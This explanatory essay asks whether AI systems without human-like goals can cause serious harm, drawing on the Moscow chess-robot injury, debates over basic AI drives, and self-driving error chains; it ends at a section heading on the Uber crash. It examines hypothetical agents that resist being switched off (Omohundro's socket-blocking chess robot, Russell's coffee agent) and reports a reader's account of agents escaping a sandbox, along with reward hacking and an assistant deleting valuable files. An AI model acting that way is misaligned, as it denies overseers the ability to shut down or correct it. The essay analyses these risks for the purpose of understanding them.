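# Whether AI systems without human-like goals can cause serious harm when they control cars and other critical functions

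## What is a machine that is indifferent to people, and why might it be dangerous?

An indifferent system gives no weight to human welfare in its decisions beyond what its designers wrote or trained into its objective, the quantity they set it to maximize or minimize. A chess computer is the usual example because its objective is to win games and doesn't include people's welfare. Some writers conclude that such a machine threatens no one, while others argue that it becomes a threat when it controls something that can hurt people, such as a car or a power grid. A small-scale example is the accident at a Moscow chess tournament in July 2022, when a chess-playing robot broke a boy's finger.

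The Moscow Chess Federation rented a robot to play against children at the Moscow Open. According to Assembly's *How to Conduct a Robot Risk Assessment*, it was a six-axis arm with a two-finger gripper and played three opponents at a time. To capture a piece, the arm first lifts the opponent's piece off the board and then puts its own piece on the empty square. McGourty's *Chess robot breaks boy's finger* reports that the robot had just removed a piece from d1 when its seven-year-old opponent recaptured there, forgetting that the arm still had a piece to put down. The gripper caught his finger and broke it. Adults needed about 15 seconds to free him, The Washington Times (2022) reported. He played again the next day with the finger in a cast.

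The officials put part of the blame on the boy. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022), Sergei Lazarev, the federation's president, said the boy had hurried when he should have given the robot time to respond. Sergei Smagin, another chess official, said in the same article that the boy had probably broken safety rules while short of time, and that this was the robot's first incident in 15 years of playing people. Lazarev also said that the federation had "nothing to do" with the programming and that the robot's operators would have to think about better protection, according to CBS News' *Chess-playing robot breaks 7-year-old boy's finger*.

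It is unclear what caused the accident and what explanation, if any, the robot's makers gave. *A robot breaks a seven-year-old's finger*, by the law lecturer O'Sullivan (2022), mentions without endorsing the possibility that the robot mistook the finger for a chess piece. The grandmaster Sergey Karjakin, quoted in The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022), guessed at "some kind of software error or something". McGourty describes the arm as on its way to put down its own piece, while The Washington Times describes it as reaching for the piece the boy had just placed. If McGourty is right, the arm may have finished a planned motion without checking the square. There is also no ground for calling the robot a superhuman player, since Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, drew with it in 2010.

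### How a chess engine chooses a move

The press accounts do not name the program that chose the Moscow robot's moves. Most chess programs, or engines, derive from a method that the mathematician Claude Shannon described before any computer could play a decent game. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) begins by listing the information a program needs about a position, which is all the information it has about the world: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which decides whether castling is legal), what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move.

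From the position the program lists the legal moves, typically about 30. For each it lists the opponent's replies, which makes roughly a thousand possibilities after one move by each side. In principle it could go on to the end of every game. Shannon estimated that this would mean 10^120 variations, and that a machine calculating one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. So the program stops after a few moves and estimates how good each resulting position is. Shannon offered a formula as an illustration. With Δ for White's number minus Black's, it comes to:

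score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns a side has. D, S and I are the numbers of its doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves it has. Suppose White has a queen where Black has a rook, and 35 legal moves to Black's 30, with everything else equal. The score is 9 − 5 + 0.5, or 4.5 in White's favour. The king's value of 200 is greater than all the other terms combined, so checkmate outweighs any gain of material.

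The program then assumes that Black will answer each White move with the reply that scores lowest for White, and it picks the move whose lowest score is highest. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores for the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first move.

Engines still follow this outline, but they have improved on it enormously. Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, discards more than 90 per cent of the possible moves to look further ahead along the rest. Its score now reflects the probability of winning, with an advantage of 1.0 meaning a 50 per cent chance. The developers once wrote the scoring rules by hand, as Shannon did, but have since replaced them with a neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. The network works from basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces,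 according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of technical notes. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, the engine is stronger than any human even on old hardware, and can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best.

This calculation does not represent people. The opponent appears only as a minimum, the worst reply from a list of legal moves, and the arithmetic is the same whether a child, a grandmaster or another program will make that reply. The calculation also has no way to represent a hand resting on d1. To play on a real board, a robot needs additional software that turns the chosen move into motions of the arm, and designers can provide for people there if they think to do so. BusinessGhana's *Chess robot breaks seven year old's finger during tournament in Russia* suggests a camera above the board that stops the arm when a foreign object comes into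 view, and a limit on the arm's force. The Moscow robot seems to have been able to identify and move chess pieces but not to respond to hands.

### What "goal" can mean

O'Sullivan noted that people joked on social media after the accident that the robot was a "sore loser" with a "bad temper". The jokes rely on an ambiguity also found in more serious writing about machines, where "goal" has at least four meanings.

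A felt desire is an experience. A child who wants to win a game feels something while playing and something else after losing. An evolved drive is a tendency produced by natural selection, such as hunger or the avoidance of injury. It may work without any feeling, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar. "Human-like goals" here means felt or evolved wants such as survival, status or revenge. These wants persist across situations, so a player who craves status in a game will crave it elsewhere too.

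An objective, whether programmed or trained, is a quantity in a procedure. Shannon's chess formula is programmed, including its coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1, which he called his own rough estimates. Stockfish's scoring network is trained. Both objectives apply only to chess positions.

People also say a machine has a goal when assuming so helps them predict what it will do. A chess player who thinks "it wants my queen" will often guess a chess engine's next move correctly without knowing anything about its code. Philosophers of mind have long used the chess computer as an example because the prediction works whether or not anything inside the machine resembles wanting.

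A chess engine has an objective, and its opponents can predict its moves by assuming it has a goal. It has no evolutionary history to give it drives, and the procedure above doesn't require feeling. People disagree about whether having an objective, or being predictable in this way, is enough to count as wanting something, but the argument that indifferent machines are dangerous depends only on their having an objective.

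### The argument

That case has four premises.

1. A system's choices ignore whatever its objective omits.
2. Every such system sometimes makes errors.
3. The harm that an error does depends on what the system controls.
4. People are giving such systems control of more and more.

It follows that an indifferent system can do serious harm without any human-like goal, and that the opportunities for such harm are growing.

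Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, set out much of this argument in a podcast interview, EconTalk's *Gary Marcus on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (2014). The host, Russ Roberts, asked why people had suddenly begun to worry about superintelligent AI when there had been so little progress towards it. Marcus agreed that nothing very exciting would happen within ten years, but he worried because nobody knew how to control the machines that would come later. In the extract that the blog Afflictor reprinted, he said that "the more autonomy that machines have, the more dangerous they are". He then imagined faulty code in three places. In a game of Angry Birds on a phone with no internet connection, the worst outcome is that the phone crashes. A program connected to the stock market might lose a couple of hundred million dollars very quickly, and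 he recalled a company that had suffered a similar loss. Machines that control trains can do physical damage, whether or not it makes sense to say they have intentions.

Marcus ended the passage by remarking, partly as reassurance, that "so far, computers have been indifferent to us". The physicist Stephen Hawking had seemed to him to treat the end of humanity as nearly certain once machines became smarter than people. Marcus replied that computers had become steadily smarter without showing any interest in people's property or health. That is a fair answer to the fear that machines will turn on us, but indifference doesn't protect passengers on a train whose control software has a bug, as Marcus had pointed out a moment earlier.

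Marcus returned to the subject in 2023, when chatbots had come into wide use. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he distinguished the danger of superhuman machines from what he called "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed, with many users and broad access to the world. "The critical variable is not intelligence but power", he wrote, giving the example that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. Much of the essay is about criminals who might use chatbots for fraud or propaganda, which is a different danger from a machine's own mistakes, but the point about power applies to both. It also applies to better systems, because a better system with more access can still do more damage when it fails.

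The premise about omission is close to a truism, and it is easy to read too much into it. Designers can include a heavy penalty for hitting pedestrians in a car's objective, and pedestrians then affect its decisions to the extent that the penalty and the car's sensors represent them. The danger comes from whatever the designers left out or represented badly, which in Moscow seems to have been a hand on the board at the wrong moment.

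Experience suggests that all complicated systems make mistakes, though engineers can prove that some short programs meet their specifications. Even chess programs make mistakes, although the rules never change and both sides see the whole board. Stockfish misses some short forced checkmates because it discards so many moves, according to its developers, and version 18 fixed a rare bug involving repeated positions, pins and *en passant* captures. Software that has to recognise people in a street works in a much less orderly environment.

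The Moscow accident supports the premise about control. The robot could hurt the boy because its chess program controlled an arm strong enough to break a bone. If the same program had been running on a phone, it could have played the same capture on d1, and the boy's quick reply would have done him no harm.

In 2014, Marcus called it reasonable to expect that people would hand more control to machines. In 2023, he cited Adept, a company that had raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool. O'Sullivan observed in 2022 that robots were increasingly working in aged care and helping people with disabilities, where a machine is in physical contact with someone who may not be able to get out of its way.

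The four premises, if true, establish only that serious harm is possible. The argument would be equally sound whether such machines killed one person a century or thousands every year. We need evidence to know how often the harm occurs, how large it is, and whether the machines make more or fewer mistakes than the people they replace would have made.

### Error, hazard and risk

Safety engineers have separate words for stages that people don't distinguish in everyday speech. An error is an output that differs from what the designers or the situation required, whether or not anyone is hurt. A missed checkmate is an error, and so was the closing of the gripper in Moscow, because the situation required the arm to stop, even if it did exactly what it was programmed to do.

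A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a car moving towards a person it has not recognised. The chess robot had created one long before 2022, in its 2010 game against Kramnik. McGourty writes that the arm paused and Kramnik held out his hand to offer a draw, then had to pull it back very fast when the robot played on. The hazard was the arm moving while his hand was within its reach. His reflexes prevented an injury, so a record of injuries alone would omit that game.

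Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, over a stated amount of use. Smagin's figure of one incident in 15 years is not enough to measure risk, because it leaves out how many games the robot played and how often a hand came near the arm. One broken finger in five hundred games would mean a much higher risk than one in a hundred thousand.

A safety-critical function is a task in which a wrong output can kill or injure people or cause large-scale damage. The Moscow robot performed one when it moved a powerful gripper among children's hands, although its other task, choosing chess moves, was not safety-critical.

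Driving is the safety-critical function with the most public evidence about automation, but the evidence is easy to misread because "self-driving" can mean very different things. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 0 a human does the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the human watches the road. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a human must take over when it signals. At level 4 the software does all the driving within set limits, such as one mapped part of a city in suitable weather, and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if it cannot continue. A level 5 car would be able to drive itself wherever a person could.

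"Driver assistance" here means level 2 automation, which steers and brakes while a human must watch the road and remains responsible. A "driverless car" is a level 4 vehicle, whose software does all the driving within set limits, with no human inside ready to take over. If driver-assistance software fails to detect a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still brake in time. In a driverless car, the software has to correct its own mistake, so the safety record of one kind of system can't be assumed to apply to the other.

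## Does a machine have to want something to be a threat?

Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that fear of machines makes sense only if machines can want things, and that they can't. Most of them were responding to warnings that machines might take over. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines able to outperform people at nearly everything might displace them, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk brought similar warnings to a much larger audience. It isn't obvious how much of the sceptics' argument applies to a car or a chess-playing arm.

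### The sceptics' case

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book in *The New York Review of Books* in October 2014. Hibbard (2014) quotes the central passage in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. Searle allowed that consciousness is irrelevant for many purposes: if a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" But he held that nothing unconscious can really have a malicious motive, because such a motive is a mental state. In his view, designers can make a machine behave as if it had a psychology, but there are no beliefs or desires behind the behaviour. According to the longer extracts in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognised, but thought it unrealistic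 that a computer would set out to destroy people for reasons of its own.

Lance Fortnow, a theorist of computation, reached a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), his post on the blog Computational Complexity, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Fortnow thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions, reads and writes memory, and produces output, and he says it has no wants. Its behaviour can still be very hard to predict, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like. Fortnow thinks people mistake this complexity for agency, and he attributes an AI system's apparent goals to its training. One of his readers asked whether human brains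 do anything fundamentally different from computing, which is a fair question. A neuron-by-neuron description of a brain wouldn't mention wants either, so the absence of wants from a computer's instructions is weak evidence that the computer has none.

Other sceptics begin with evolution. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who then directed AI research at Facebook, argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in human evolution, where clever primates rose in the group and had more offspring. Intelligent animals of other species don't always seek dominance. Orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for mates. Because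 AI systems have not gone through natural selection, Zador and LeCun argue, they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the same argument about survival. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry (2026) traces the idea of a machine that refuses to be switched off through films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. In *What Does AI Want?*, he blames the word "goal" for this idea. He argues that a programmed "goal" is a narrow target, without the impulse to self-preservation that comes only with the goals of evolved creatures. Without a request, he writes, today's systems will "just sit there impassively until the end of time".

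Boudry treats deception the same way. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, as when a harmless moth's markings fool predators. A false statement doesn't help a language model do either, so he calls it only the appearance of deception, though he adds that the appearance can be worrying enough.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected in 2014 that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy" (excerpted in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*). He wrote that expecting AI to start acting for its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. In the lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) separated the two qualities with a two-by-two table. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night have plenty of autonomy and little intelligence.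 AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the opposite. It chooses moves superbly, but it "doesn't even know it won" and can't decide to play another game.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that a malevolent machine would need both an intention and an understanding of human goals. He thought the Roomba was perhaps the most wilful robot at the time. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, and circles over a dirty patch until its acoustic sensor stops detecting grit. But it has no concept of humans, and it treats a person in its path like any other obstacle.

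### What the sceptics concede

None of this makes an automated car safe, and most of these writers don't suggest that it does. Zador and LeCun list "failures in life-critical applications" among the real risks of AI, alongside economic disruption and weapons. Fortnow worries about malicious misuse and about people trusting a machine to do something it can't. Boudry points out that a virus can wreak havoc without wanting to kill anyone, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

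Etzioni points out that computer viruses have no intelligence but can do enormous damage because they copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's permission. He expected self-driving technology to prevent many of the more than 30,000 deaths a year on American roads. In an interview a year earlier, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he dismissed the idea that a hundred self-driving cars might get together and decide to take the White House. But he also said he would be "pretty uncomfortable" with a car that had no steering wheel or brake pedal, and that a human and an automated system together could be safer than either alone. These views are consistent because a car with no goals of its own can still fail to brake.

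The Roomba's ignorance of people, which Brooks offers as a reassurance, rarely matters because the machine is light and slow. It senses obstacles and slows down before it reaches them, whether they are chair legs or toddlers. A two-tonne vehicle with the same ignorance would be a serious hazard. Brooks also describes a better design, Baxter, a factory robot from his later company, Rethink Robotics. When Baxter detects that it has hit a person, it stops moving forward and backs off. It has no more malice or kindness than a Roomba, but its designers gave it a response to contact, which the Moscow chess robot seems to have lacked.

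Hibbard, a computer scientist, replied to Searle that the danger of AI comes from its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. He wrote that computers that drive cars and fly planes plainly endanger people, and that Google had gone to great efforts to design safety into its cars for that reason. Searle could have accepted this without changing his view. He had already said that a car can drive without consciousness, so it can also crash without it, but he denied that the crash could be malicious.

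Writers who disagree about superintelligence tend to agree that ordinary machines can be dangerous. *Dutch National TV* (2014), a blog post by REINS, a Utrecht University research project on responsible intelligent systems, endorsed the philosopher Jos de Mul's view that handing responsibilities to machines is dangerous even when the machines are far less intelligent than people. A harder question is whether a machine with no feelings could act against people deliberately, as a step in a plan.

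### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine could be a threat even if its goal seemed harmless. His example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose objective is to win as many chess games as possible against good players.

1. The robot compares possible futures by the number of games it wins in them.
2. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so that future scores badly.
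3. The robot can predict that a person may unplug it, and it has some action available that would prevent this.
4. The action leads to more expected wins, so it scores higher than doing nothing.
5. The robot takes the action. Its objective gives no negative weight to hurting the person, so it will hurt the person if that is the most effective method.

Suppose the robot expects to win 900 of its next 1,000 games if it stays plugged in, but there is a 20 per cent chance that a technician will unplug it for good before the next game. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.8 × 900 = 720 wins. If it spends the time of five games blocking access to the socket, it can expect 0.9 × 995 = 895.5 wins. It therefore blocks the socket because doing so increases its expected wins, without any fear of death.

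The same reasoning gives the robot other subgoals. More computing power and more money would improve its chess, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them, which doesn't require any feeling. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that people kept accusing him of treating machines as human, although he thought the logic applied equally to companies and bacteria. He also acknowledged exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

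Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a simpler version of the argument in a Facebook debate with Zador and LeCun after they published their article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell proposed a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan includes pressing the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, which is correct if pressing the button doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

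LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics, but he objected that anyone able to build a very powerful machine would know better than to give it such an objective without safeguards. He compared the concern to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when everyone fits brakes. He argued that designers could add terms to the objective and change them when something went wrong, and that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee.

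Zador doubted that killing would be the best solution outside the toy model, since humans retaliate and a capable robot would have many other options. Russell answered that he meant only to show that dangerous behaviour doesn't depend on built-in emotions. One of Zador's alternatives was an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch, but Russell pointed out that people also want to avoid a machine nobody can switch off.

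LeCun's safeguard works in the chess example if it is strong enough. If the designers subtract 200 wins from the robot's score whenever it interferes with the socket, blocking the socket scores 695.5, which is less than 720, so the robot leaves it alone. The penalty stops working once the chance that the technician will unplug the robot passes about 23 per cent. At 50 per cent, for example, doing nothing is worth only 450 wins, so the robot blocks the socket again. A penalty of 900 wins would work at any probability.

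It would still cover only the socket. The robot could copy itself to another computer or talk the technician out of shutting it down, and the designers would have to anticipate those possibilities too. Richard Mallah, also in the Facebook debate, objected that there are too many such caveats to add each one to an objective. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning researcher who moderated much of the exchange, thought the remaining disagreement was about tolerance for risk. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but Russell wasn't, given the stakes.

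### Does a chess program's goal extend beyond the board?

Omohundro's robot is very different from existing chess programs, and REINS's *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, another post on the Utrecht blog, argues that he missed the difference. A chess program's designers define its search space, the set of possibilities through which it looks for a good choice. In chess, this space consists of positions and legal moves, and the program's goal has no meaning outside it. Torturing a grandmaster is outside that space, so the program never evaluates it as an option, and extra computing power will only make it search the same game more deeply.

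This is right about Stockfish. Its list of legal moves will never include disabling a technician, whatever hardware it runs on. The argument about unplugging applies only to a system that represents the technician and the socket, can act on them, and adds up wins over future games. Shannon's formula scores a position within a single game, so a program that uses it does not score a future higher for containing more games.

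REINS then considers an algorithm whose search space does include actions outside chess, and dismisses the case as begging the question. It argues that people who teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. But here REINS concedes the premise Omohundro's argument depends on, because he was describing a robot that can act in the world. The objection holds for chess programs but not for systems that can act outside the game.

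In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without consulting the objective, so they could not invent new ways to achieve it. That has changed with agents, programs built on language models that can write code, run it and use other software for hours at a time. One reader of Boudry's essay replied by describing a recent incident. By the reader's account, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over a weekend with no human intervening. The reader argued that the system needed only competence at its task, not malice. Boudry may still be right that such a system would sit idle without a task, but people build agents to carry out tasks.

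Giving a planner more possible actions doesn't necessarily lead to violence. A planner whose objective is never to lose a game of chess might refuse to play. The trouble is that its designers may not have anticipated the solution it finds.

The search-space objection also covers only what a program can plan, and a program can have effects it didn't plan, as happened in Moscow. For a car or a chess robot, this matters more than the dispute about unplugging, because a system can injure people it has no way to represent.

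Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book Fortnow was criticising, say that an AI "wants" an outcome if it overcomes obstacles and keeps steering towards that outcome, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. Their example in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. When Kasparov first played it, in 1996, it sacrificed a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", which it had found by brute search. Because Deep Blue's programmers understood its code, Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that it took no pleasure in chess and had no ambition to be the best. It still wanted to win in their sense, because it behaved as though it did.

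Fortnow rejects this as substituting "metaphor for mechanism". Saying that Deep Blue "wants" to win is harmless when it helps someone guess the machine's next move. It becomes misleading when they expect the machine to want to survive as well, as a human player would. Omohundro's reasoning does connect pursuing a goal with trying to survive, but only for systems that can represent and affect their own survival, which Deep Blue couldn't do.

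Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superhuman AI would fully understand what its owners meant and wouldn't care, so they reject the picture of it as a runaway lawnmower that destroys things without understanding. Russell makes the same distinction in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replying to Brooks's argument that a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answers that the program might understand them completely, but if its objective gives those problems no weight, the understanding won't change what it does. He notes that making a self-driving car a better driver won't lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

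### What the objective leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) gives a general account of how an objective goes wrong that doesn't mention survival or power. He considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them. Such a system, he writes, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

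If the system can gain a little on something its objective counts by giving up a lot of something the objective leaves out, its score goes up despite the loss. It therefore keeps making the trade until it reaches a physical limit or a rule. Variables that can't be traded this way may not change, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often".

A planner that chooses the speed of a car shows this with one variable. The car has to travel along a street 1,000 metres long, at any constant speed *v* between 5 and 15 metres per second, or 18 to 54 km/h. If the designers ask only for the shortest journey, the planner minimises:

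time = 1000/*v*

The journey takes 200 seconds at 5 m/s, 100 seconds at 10 m/s and about 67 seconds at 15 m/s. Every increase in speed saves time, so the planner picks 15 m/s, the upper limit its designers set. It would pick that speed both on an empty road and outside a school as children were leaving, because nothing in its objective differs between the two. If the limit had been 30 m/s, it would have picked 30.

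Now suppose they add a term for harm. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so *v*² can stand very roughly for how badly a collision would hurt someone. The planner minimises:

cost = 1000/*v* + 0.5*v*²

The slope of this curve is −1000/*v*² + *v*, which is zero when *v*³ = 1000, so the cost is lowest at 10 m/s, where it is 100 + 50 = 150. At 15 m/s it is 66.7 + 112.5, or about 179, and at 5 m/s it is 200 + 12.5 = 212.5. At 10 m/s the journey takes 33 seconds longer than at 15 m/s, and the car carries less than half the energy into any collision.

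The planner still only minimises a formula, though a different one, and the result depends on a coefficient the designers chose. That coefficient, 0.5, sets how many seconds of delay they will accept for a given reduction in danger. With a coefficient of 4, the best speed would be 5 m/s. With anything below about 0.15, it would go back to 15 m/s, so a designer who gives harm a weight of 0.1 gets the same speed as one who leaves it out. The improved formula still produces the same speed for the empty road and the school street because it has no term for how many people are nearby.

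The planner's arithmetic was correct in both cases. The speed of 15 m/s was an error only because the situation required a lower one, and checking the software against its specification wouldn't reveal the error if the specification was to minimize time.

Researchers have seen simple trained systems do the same thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered. It learned to put a bucket over its head, so that it saw none, and stopped watering. Etzioni, despite his scepticism, gave a similar imaginary example. He asks an assistant to reduce the space used on his hard drive, without telling it which files are valuable, and it deletes a dataset that took years to assemble, along with a funding proposal and every copy of it.

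Russell's real-world example was Facebook. In the debate, LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He meant this as evidence that people notice bad objectives and correct them. Russell took it as evidence for his own side, because a large company full of experts had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both readings are fair. Facebook could correct its objective after seeing the side effects, but a carmaker that learns from a fatal crash that its objective left something out can fix it only after someone has died.

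Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that the most advanced systems will have this weakness in such a crude form. Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to run trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Language models learn a great deal about what people value from their training text, so designers don't have to write every consideration into a formula.

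That is a good response to the cancer story, and it means Etzioni's 2017 claim that no machine had even a modicum of common sense is now out of date. It is weaker evidence of how a model will act, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and do something else during a long task. Because a speed planner can't read, the response doesn't apply to it.

### Seeking power and doing damage

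Omohundro's example isn't enough to show that machines will seek power. He gave his robot exactly one goal, so it has nothing to hold it back. Thorstad argues that power may help a wide range of systems achieve their goals, but it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, because most agents have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. It would take a further argument to show that machines would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

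Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better by keeping more options available. An agent that is off cannot move to any other state. Suppose an agent can either enter the off state and stay there, or enter a room with two places and stay in whichever has the higher reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. The off state has the highest reward in two of these assignments, and one of the places in the room has it in the other four. An agent with a random assignment will therefore avoid the off state more often than not, and the tendency grows stronger as the room contains more places.

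Thorstad objects that real designers don't assign rewards at random, so counting possible assignments reveals little about what a particular machine will do. He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same count, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to remedy. If that seems absurd, because any sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then the counting is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, and he doesn't claim to have shown that it can't happen.

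Both sides in that debate are talking about goal-directed planners, which model the world, predict that someone may stop them, and choose actions accordingly. A system can cause damage without doing any of this. The speed planner compares numbers between 5 and 15, and it could be running in thousands of cars. It has no representation of its off switch and would never resist being turned off, but a car moving at 15 m/s travels another 15 metres for every second someone takes to reach the switch.

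## How does an error in a self-driving car become an injury?

Before a self-driving car can choose a speed, its software has to work out what is on the road and where everything is going, and it repeats this work many times a second. Most designs divide driving into five steps: sensing, recognising objects, predicting their movement, planning a path, and moving the car. Each step relies on the one before it, so if an early step gets the scene wrong, the car can hit someone even when the planner's choice is sensible for the scene it received.

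### From sensor to brake

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, and is one of the fullest public accounts of how an error leads to an injury. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light and had a range of over 100 metres. Glare, rain or dirt can spoil a sensor's readings, and a lorry or the car's own bodywork can block its view. Engineers therefore combine several kinds of sensor with overlapping views, so that one can make up for another.

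Software then groups the readings into objects, gives each a label such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, and tracks it over time. The software can miss an object, mislabel it or lose track of it. New readings arrive within a fraction of a second and often correct the mistake. A cautiously designed car also brakes for anything solid in the road, whether or not the software can identify it.

The label affects the software's prediction of what the object will do. Uber's system predicted a vehicle's path from its recent positions and the assumption that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. Predictions often fail because people turn without signalling or step off a kerb without looking. The software keeps revising its predictions, but the car also needs enough room to stop when one is wrong.

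The planner chooses a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted paths of everything around the car. If its rules or objective omit something important, it can choose badly even when the predictions are right. A separate emergency braking system can catch the mistake if it has its own sensors and can override the planner. In a test car, a human behind the wheel may catch it too. A driverless car can send a question to a remote worker, but that helps only if the car can safely wait for the answer.

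Finally, computers turn the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. A motor or a brake can fail, and even a working brake takes time to build up force. Backup components and fault-monitoring software deal with many of these problems. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked malfunctions on a five-point scale, according to documents it released after a crash (Cruise, 2024). The scale ran from malfunctions that let the car finish its shift to ones that made it stop quickly in its lane.

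Some newer systems replace most of this chain with a single neural network, which learns from recorded driving to turn sensor data directly into a path. This removes one source of error, because engineers no longer have to decide in advance which labels one program should pass to the next, but it also makes faults harder to find. When the programs are separate, an engineer may be able to see in the log that the software labelled a woman a bicycle at a particular moment, and can then look up the rule that the label triggered. In a single network, the same mistake may depend on millions of learned numbers, so engineers have to look for the cause by replaying the scene with small changes or searching the training data for gaps. Some developers also train the network to produce labels and predicted paths, partly so that they have something to inspect.

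Errors also differ in their causes. A component may break, or a bug may stop a program from meeting its specification. Sometimes every part works as specified, but the specification doesn't cover the situation. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) distinguishes such "functional insufficiencies" from defects in implementation. The speed planner that counted only journey time had a functional insufficiency. Investigators found no broken sensor behind the Uber or Cruise crashes, and Waymo's trouble with school buses came from two features that each had a reasonable purpose.

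### A missing category: Uber in Tempe, 2018

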